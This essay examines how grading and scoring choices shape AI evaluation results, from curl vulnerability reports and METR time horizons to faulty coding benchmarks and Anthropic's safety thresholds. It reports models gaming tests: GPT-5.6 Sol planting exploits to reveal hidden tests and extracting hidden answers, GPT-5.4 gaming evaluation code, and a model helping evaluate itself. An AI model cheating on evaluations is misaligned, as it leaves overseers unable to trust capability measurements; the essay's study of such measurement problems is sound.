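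Mythos Preview's first report on curl, received on May 6, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behavior that curl's documentation already covered, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded on daniel.haxx.se that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", though he praised AI tools in general as far better than older code analyzers. Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in it. By contrast, Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

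Counting accepted reports also does not account for the flaws a model missed. The next curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. At least 17 of them had not been on Mythos's list. Other AI-assisted searches had low acceptance rates too. A review by the security company Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, produced 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described the results, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

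In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 more reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the team had accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards and recommended a change that would have created a vulnerability. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. This suggests that Anthropic's high figure and the maintainers' low one can both be right.

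The curl team had raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the fall from 15–16% in April to 11% in November doesn't show that AI reports got worse. The team raised it partly because models kept finding problems in combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. Anthropic's service had not exaggerated the severity of the flaws much. It rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium, which curl lowered to low.

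A more serious curl flaw shows that even a working exploit can require judgment. An Anthropic researcher used the same service to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, and supplied a reproducible demonstration. The maintainers called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, but rated it high instead of critical because an attack would succeed only if many details of the victim's system matched. According to daniel.haxx.se, a real attack would most likely just cause a crash.

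### What to state beside a success

A published success count is much easier to interpret if the grader also reports the target, its defenses, the number of attempts and the help the model received. The table lists these details for three results.

| Result | Target | Defenses | Attempts | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 2 Firefox exploits | Imitation of part of Firefox 147 | Sandbox and others off | Several hundred runs | Flaws already found |
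| Mythos Preview: 157 ExploitGym tasks | 898 known flaws in the Linux kernel, V8 and other software | Off | Two hours per task | Description of the flaw and an input that triggers it |
| Mythos Preview: 21 ExploitBench flaws | 41 known flaws in V8 | V8 sandbox on | Three trials in each of two setups | The developers' fix for the flaw |

In all three tests, the model started from a known flaw, so none of them measures whether it could find and exploit one alone. Carlini and colleagues give examples of that. In one, Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a target remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. A grader reporting such a case should say who chose the target, whether anyone corrected the model, and how many similar requests failed.

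Leaving out failed attempts can also make an attack look much cheaper than it was. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and acknowledge that the lower one makes sense only in hindsight.

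## What happens when grading rules are settled after the outputs are seen?

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks but couldn't measure the model reliably, because the result depended so heavily on how to score the runs in which the model had cheated. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's time) at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

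METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

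| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

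METR already had a rule of counting cheating as failure, so it did not choose the 11.3-hour figure because it liked the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would be more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6. Without a standing rule, people could have picked whichever figure in the table supported their opinion of OpenAI.

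Even a standing rule requires judgment after the runs are finished. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. The reviewers have to distinguish forbidden tricks from clever solutions, and any cheating they miss still counts as a success.

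GPT-5.4 seems to have caused a similar problem in April. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that its time horizon was 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours, so the scoring rule alone would decide which model came first. These figures may be unreliable because the article is AI-generated, relays results from an unnamed observer, and describes the time horizon as the time a model can work on its own, a reading that METR explicitly rejects. METR's update log records only that GPT-5.4 was added on April 10.

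### Ten runs and three scores

The same set of runs can produce very different success rates depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 3/10, or 30%. Dropping them gives 3/6, or 50%, and counting them as successes gives 7/10, or 70%.

Dropping the cheats may look like the neutral choice, since it neither rewards nor punishes them. But it assumes that the model would have done as well on those four attempts as on the other six. If *q* is the chance that an honest attempt would have succeeded where the model cheated, its honest success rate is

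(3 + 4*q*) / 10

The three scores correspond to *q* = 0, *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 1. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, *q* is near 0 and 30% is about right. But *q* may be near 1 if the model cheats to save time on tasks it could have solved. Testers can't tell which is true from the ten runs alone. They would have to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

Dropping runs can also change which tasks the test contains. If a model cheats in every attempt at a hard task, that task disappears from the data and the remaining tasks are easier on average. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks.

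METR's standing rule makes sense for measuring useful work, since a customer can't use code that passes the tests only by cheating. It is less suited to estimating the most a model could do, because it counts every cheat as if the model couldn't have done the task honestly.

### From success rates to hours

In the ten-run example, the highest score is 2.3 times the lowest, while METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest. Much of the extra difference comes from converting success rates into hours. METR (2026) models the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human *t* hours. The formula is equivalent to

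*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. If β were 0.6 and the ten runs in the example were all on ten-hour tasks, the three success rates would give horizons of 2.4, 10 and 41 hours. The longest horizon would be 17 times the shortest, although the highest success rate is only 2.3 times the lowest.

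The real calculation is even less stable, because METR estimates the slope from the same data. Successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which moves the 50% point further out. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long ones, its success rate never falls to 50% within the data, and METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to find the horizon. The 270-hour horizon is at least nine times as long as the longest task. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

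In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was much steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks. In another check, METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because of a handful of tasks. When a few tasks affect the horizon this much, a decision about how to score cheating on some of them can easily dominate the result.

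### Criteria that people discover by grading

METR could decide in advance that cheating would count as failure, even though it couldn't list every trick. But in many tests, people don't know all their criteria until they have read some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. The standard task was to check a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

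The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

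Suppose an output lists five entities, four of which are proper nouns. It fails under the first version of the rule and passes under the second, so its grade depends on when the grader reads it. If the grader reads all of model A's outputs before model B's, B gets the more lenient rule. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, which treats the outputs equally but applies a standard the grader no longer believes in.

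Other questions hadn't occurred to the participants. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hashtag symbol. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. Their study had nine practitioners work for about an hour, mostly on a task they hadn't chosen, which isn't enough to establish this for every kind of grading. An exam board that has marked the same subject for decades probably meets fewer surprises. But new models often produce new kinds of output, so the people grading them are in a position more like that of the nine practitioners. First Proof's editors changed their scoring after the first graded batch exposed weaknesses, but they applied the new scale only to new proofs.

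Loosening a criterion after seeing the outputs is riskier than adding one. A grader who notices a new kind of fault can add a criterion and regrade the earlier outputs, which usually makes the test better. When a grader loosens a criterion because a model keeps failing it, the criterion may really have been too strict, but the grader may also have got used to the model's mistakes.

### When the reference answer is wrong

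Sometimes the outputs show that the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and the researchers converted symbolic answers into numbers so that a program could check them. In October 2026, the researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, had solved 49 of the 50.

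The evaluators first thought Astra had gotten several more problems wrong. After a closer look and consultation with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases, and each corrected solution added two percentage points to its score.

Correcting the errors in the key was clearly right, but this check started from answers that looked wrong, so some answers that looked right may also have been misjudged. The risk is small in this test because the answers are numbers that a model can't easily guess. A wrong answer would pass only if the model made the same mistake as the expert. That could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper, but it should be rare. A more realistic worry is that an expert who knows the model's answer may stop looking for mistakes after arriving at the same number. A check by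 a second expert who hadn't seen the model's answer could remove this doubt.

Chandra and colleagues also widened the answer key after the final runs. An automated analysis had found two problems whose wording left some conventions open, so the key now accepts the choices the tested models made. This is fair to those models, but a future model could fail for choosing another reasonable convention.

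### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks in 2026 and withdrew its support for both. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that METR's maintainers had used in their study of AI-written code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

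Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

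The 59.4% applies only to the tasks on which o3 had trouble, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so this would explain why progress had slowed.

But some models were passing tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI found 31 such successes by GPT-5.2. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes. The tests required that detail, but the task description didn't mention it. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. The benchmark was therefore failing some correct work and rewarding some models for remembering the answers.

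METR's maintainers had found much less evidence of false fails, with the tests rejecting valid work on only one of the 27 tasks they checked. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3 and counted faults that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted cases in which the tests had actually rejected one. An unfair test does not always produce a false fail, since the AI-written change it rejects may also be wrong.

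In February, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

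Some of the faults made the benchmark too easy. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little and could therefore pass incomplete fixes. The agents found this problem in only 4.1%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model passed every sound task, 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken ones. If 30% of tasks were broken, its score on the sound ones could be from 72% to 100%, so correcting the benchmark might lower or raise its score.

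Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its findings on July 9, just after the rival model Grok 4.5 had passed GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Critics accused OpenAI of bad faith, saying it had used the benchmark to advertise its coding ability and rejected it once a competitor was ahead. The article adds that people in the industry had already seen signs of distorted scores and that some had moved to newer tests.

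OpenAI gives reasons unrelated to Grok. It uses such scores in decisions about safety and deployment, so errors can give a false picture of what a model can do. The tests came from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution. OpenAI adds that better models now make these faults easier to find.

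Convenient timing is a fairly weak objection to OpenAI's findings. Each of the 286 tasks was reviewed five times, and a project of 1,430 reviews probably began before Grok 4.5's score appeared. OpenAI had also abandoned SWE-bench Verified on similar grounds five months earlier. OpenAI did choose when to publish, which is a good reason to ask for its evidence, but the timing has no bearing on whether the test is faulty.

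I think the critics would have a better case if they asked which benchmarks developers choose to audit.

If a developer looks for faults only in the tests on which its own models do badly, the remaining tests will overstate those models' ability, even if every fault it reports is real.

### Checking only the failures

The same bias can arise within a single test. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 50 good and 50 bad, and the grader misjudges 10% of each group. The grader passes 45 good outputs and 5 bad ones, so the score is 50, which happens to be correct.

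Now experts re-check the 50 failures and make no mistakes. They find the 5 good outputs that the grader had rejected, and the score rises to 55. If they also re-check the 50 passes, they find the 5 bad outputs among them, and the score returns to 50.

After the one-sided audit, 95 of the 100 verdicts are correct, up from 90, but the total score is less accurate because the false fails no longer cancel out the false passes. A developer could truthfully report that every change was a correction and still have an inflated score. If it audited only its own model this way, it would gain a five-point lead over an equally good rival.

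The result can be worse when good outputs are rare. If only 10 of the 100 outputs are good, the same grader passes 9 good ones and 9 bad ones, for a score of 18. Re-checking only the failures raises the score to 19, while re-checking everything lowers it to 10.

A one-sided audit can also lower a score. Re-checking only the passes in the first example would lower the score from 50 to 45, which might suit a developer that wants its model to look harmless. METR's search for cheating can likewise only lower a score, but METR also repairs broken tasks and checks whether a model had enough computing budget, and both steps can raise it.

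People often re-check only the failures simply because expert time is expensive. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks. For four of them, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The physicists reviewed 98 of its 202 questions and blamed the question or its reference solution in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. After they removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

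Removing questions that a model always fails raises its score whether or not the questions are faulty. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 questions' worth of credit, and 96 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. The evidence that the questions were bad therefore has to come from the physicists' reasons for rejecting each one, not from the size of the rise. The physicists didn't look for faults in the other 104 questions, where the model might have matched a wrong reference solution. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the old and new scores are for different sets of questions.

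Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, avoids most of this problem. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered, repaired 29 and removed only one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. This is much better evidence that faulty questions had caused the benchmark to understate the model's ability, although the repairs required judgment too.

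The audit of exam questions chosen because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed them increased Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 from 0.3 points to 3, while the CMT-Benchmark audit reduced Sol's lead there from 7.5 points to 2. Differences this small could be due to chance, but their direction is consistent with the idea that choosing questions by one model's failures favors that model.

### Telling a correction from a convenient change

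A correction deserves more trust if its reason would hold for any model. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. An extra term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR removed the term's effect for every model, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The reason for the correction was mathematical and would have been equally valid if the horizons had risen.

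The reason for changing a coding test can be equally general. A test that requires a function name nobody mentioned is unfair to every model, including one that guesses the name. But "the model clearly understood the problem" is a poor reason to pass a failed output unless the grader also checks every other model's failures for signs of understanding.

The people making the correction should also re-check both passes and failures. If they can't re-check everything, a random sample of each will show whether the errors are mostly in one group. In the example with 50 good outputs, 20 passes and 20 failures would contain about two errors each on average, so the auditors would see that they shouldn't correct only one side. Small samples give rough estimates, but a rough estimate of the false passes is much better than assuming there are none.

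Finally, evaluators should publish the old and new scores. METR did this for all the models affected by its curve-fitting mistake, so readers could see which ones gained or lost. Ansari and colleagues also give scores from before and after their audits. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro without giving corrected scores. If it had published the results of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 on the tasks its reviewers considered sound, readers could have seen whether the faults affected Grok's lead.

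Some choices remain open even when evaluators meet all these conditions. After fixing its mistake, METR tried several other reasonable curves on the data for Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. METR published it alongside the other alternatives and warned that the choice of tasks was probably a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

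## How should grading be fixed and reported when a safety decision depends on it?

A graded score is rarely the only basis for a safety decision. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, and a separate internal team criticized the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic had set thresholds for many of the tests beforehand. A score below the threshold helped rule out a dangerous ability, but a score above it didn't prove that the model had the ability, so the decision then had to rest on other evidence.

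### The cautious direction

Suppose a grader thinks a plan has a 50% chance of working. Whether to count it as a success depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In a test for dangerous abilities, let *p* be the chance that the plan works, *M* the cost of missing a real danger, and *N* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Counting the plan as a success is the better choice when

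*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, or *p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the grader should pass any plan with more than a 10% chance of working.

Now suppose someone wants to use the plan, and will gain *G* if it works and lose *L* if it doesn't. Relying on it makes sense when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the plan needs a better than 90% chance of working. A plan with a chance between 10% and 90% therefore passes the first test and fails the second. Lenient grading is cautious for judging whether a model is dangerous, but strict grading is cautious for judging whether anyone can rely on it, so a general benchmark whose scores people use for both purposes can't be cautious for both.

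Caution in danger tests has a downside, because safeguards also get in the way of legitimate research. It can also build up unnoticed. Suppose three graders each err independently on 10% of outputs, and an output counts as a success if any of them passes it. Together they will pass 27% of the bad outputs, and a model with a true success rate of 10% will appear to succeed 34% of the time. An evaluator might then also take the best result from several versions of the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and compare it with a threshold already set low to be safe. After all these steps, nobody can say how cautious the result is. It is usually better to grade as accurately as possible and put the caution in the threshold, where readers can see it.

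### Twenty protocols on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once at least half the protocols a model writes are workable for people with basic training. The developer has the model write 20 protocols for a harmless procedure. Seven have no serious errors. Five have one error that would ruin the result, but a person with basic training should notice it. The other eight have a ruinous error that only a specialist would catch.

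Seven of 20 protocols (35%) pass under a rubric that fails any protocol that wouldn't work if someone followed it to the letter, so the model stays below the threshold. Twelve (60%) pass under a rubric that allows errors the intended user would correct, so the model needs stronger safeguards.

Both rubrics are defensible. The second fits the policy better, since the policy is about what people could do with the model's help, but it relies on the graders' guess about what those people would notice. If they would catch only two of the five obvious errors, the success rate is 45% and the model is below the threshold again. A laboratory that wants a robot to run the protocols unsupervised should use the 35%. The most useful report would give the counts of seven, five and eight, so that readers can see that the decision depends on the group of five.

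Anthropic's virology trial shows how changing a threshold can change the reading of a later result. Biologists with doctorates wrote a long protocol with a model's help, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important signal of increasing capability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better reflected the difficulties people would face in carrying out a complex protocol. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect its result. Claude Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3, according to *Section 2*, which would have counted as an important signal under the old threshold but not the new one.

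The change from 4.5 failures to 1.8 is easier to defend because Anthropic announced it before publishing the result it would have affected, and gave a reason that applies to any model. But requiring fewer failures makes the threshold harder for a model to meet, which is less cautious in a test for danger. Anthropic could have kept 4.5 as an early warning and added 1.8 as a second threshold.

A fixed mark also means little if the test conditions change. Participants averaged 8.4 critical failures in two days with Opus 4, 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5, and 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Opus 4.6 was a worse assistant than Opus 4.5 or its users did worse because they had one day less.

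### Procedures that limit discretion

The most basic safeguard against grading toward a convenient result is to write the rubric and the pass mark before testing the final model. Anthropic does this for a test in which models analyze measurements of RNA sequences and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given the task to 57 people. Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores, which Claude Mythos 5.1 passed, and another at the best person's score.

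The resources given to people and models should also be fixed. In this test, the people had up to three hours, while each model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens. MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times as many resources and cautions that the test may understate what the models can do.

Evaluators can develop a rubric on outputs from earlier models, so that they work out most of their criteria before the result matters. In the RNA test, Anthropic found that two other measures distinguished recent models better than the original measures did. It now reports both sets but applies its marks only to the original measures, which lets it learn from the outputs without changing what counts as a notable result. The obvious next step would be to set marks for the new measures before testing another model, but Anthropic has chosen not to.

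Dated versions and a log of changes let outsiders check how scores were revised after publication. The system card for Opus 4.6 opens with such a log. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that better cheating detection had found three more illegitimate successes on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. It marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic found 11 suspicious successes, blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the second score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. These changes are small, but readers can see that Anthropic used two different rules and calculate how much the choice mattered.

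Publishing results from both versions of a test is even more informative. On the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, Mythos 5 scored higher, at 0.59 to Opus 5's 0.55. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models scored far above the expert average on both versions. A reader who saw only one version might still have concluded that one model was better at virology.

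The log should cover thresholds as well as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A finding of "not crossed" in June may therefore rest on a slightly different threshold from the same finding in November.

Independent double grading is common in academic tests, including First Proof and GDPval, but expert panels for dangerous abilities tend to be small. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts to judge Mythos 5.1, with only three for chemistry. The chemists rated uplift at 3, 3 and 0, which gives a median of 3, a mean of 2 and a minimum of 0. Because the result depends on which summary is reported, a panel this small needs a rule for handling disagreements, written before anyone sees the ratings. For a danger test, the rule should probably require the experts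 to explain large differences and keep the highest rating in the report.

Outside graders would help too. MCNAIR found it highly concerning that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to a similar version to examine other risks. Independence is also threatened, less obviously, when a model helps evaluate itself. Anthropic acknowledges that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6 and to analyze the results. A model with harmful goals could use that role to influence its own test results. Anthropic found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals and does not think the risk was significant, but it warns that teams short of time may accept code they don't fully understand.

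Evaluators can also report the result under every defensible rubric, as METR did with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. This quickly becomes unwieldy, since three pass marks, two rules for cheating and two sets of graders produce 12 results. To keep the report manageable, evaluators can name the main result in advance and report every alternative that would change the decision.

### Sixteen employees and five follow-ups

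One of Anthropic's most important judgments about Opus 4.6 depended on a survey. Its policy at the time set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software and tools could let the model replace such a researcher.

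Of the 16, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was zero out of 16.

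Asking people to explain inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question or become more optimistic after thinking about it. Anthropic also had not fixed how many positive answers would change its conclusion. It expected a model that had crossed the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, so even the original five might not have been enough.

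METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the zero was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people gave that answer after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

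METR's more serious criticism is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been that nobody expected the model to cross the threshold. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommends more neutral wording, because the survey introduced its key question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

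METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to support this conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process "is breaking down".

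Anthropic could have avoided much of this by deciding in writing beforehand which inconsistencies would lead to a follow-up, asking everyone the same questions, and publishing the answers from before and after the follow-up. The consequences were limited because Anthropic admitted it was in a gray area and prepared the extra report on sabotage risks it had promised for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. It had made that promise so that complying with its policy wouldn't depend on such subjective judgments.

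### When a fixed rubric is wrong or out of date

The main objection to fixing a rubric early is that nobody can foresee every good answer. A rubric that rewards only the expected methods will fail a model that succeeds with a new one. This mistake is especially serious in a test for dangerous capabilities, because the most inventive model may look the safest.

A pass mark, even a carefully written one, also becomes useless for telling models apart once every new model passes it. One of Anthropic's tests asked models to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower marks on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. By the time Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it had stopped running its automatic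 tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

The best way to handle valid answers that the rubric rejects is to set a procedure for exceptions in advance, along with the rubric. A grader who finds such an answer can record the grade the rubric gives and flag the output. A second expert, who doesn't know which model wrote it, then decides whether to accept it. If they do, the evaluators issue a new version of the rubric, regrade every model's outputs and publish both sets of scores. This takes expert time, but much less than letting graders improvise on every output.

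Test designers can also avoid many of these cases by grading results instead of methods. In the RNA test, the design score depends on how well the best proposed sequence functions, so a strange design gets full credit if it works. Grading results is harder when nobody can safely carry out the plan.

Tests need to be replaced before models outgrow them. MCNAIR found that Anthropic had apparently added no new automatic test for novel-weapons capability since May 28, 2026. Writing harder questions may not be enough, because someone still has to decide what score would be dangerous. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on part of a "creative biology" test, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic still treated this as a weak signal because it didn't know what score would show that a model could help develop a new weapon.

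### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's policy sets its higher biology threshold at a model able to take the place of the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team using such a model could do the whole job without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. This definition identifies whom graders should compare the model with, but it doesn't specify a test, a rubric, a number of graders or a pass mark.

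In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
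- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said that they could not have finished in time without the model.

The feasibility scores are good evidence that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, since a team with a world-leading specialist should do better than 3 out of 10. The time estimate suggests the opposite. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders thought the model had made the work roughly seven times as fast. The participants' answers also suggest that the model helped a lot, but they are opinions about what people could have done without it rather than grades for their work.

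In weighing these results, Anthropic described the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a small variation was. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but bad at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. Graded scores provided much of the evidence, but experts' judgment determined what they meant for the threshold.

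The feasibility scores might be too low, because the teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from their products and tools rather than the model's abilities. If those problems made the reports worse, a team with better tools could get more out of the same model. The cautious response would be to repeat part of the exercise with the problems fixed, or at least to have graders mark which faults the tools probably caused.

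Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but called such marginal assessments "a function of vibes". He says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and people then decide whether the new model has crossed the threshold. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he wants to know what higher number would have crossed it, and the results he quotes don't include one.

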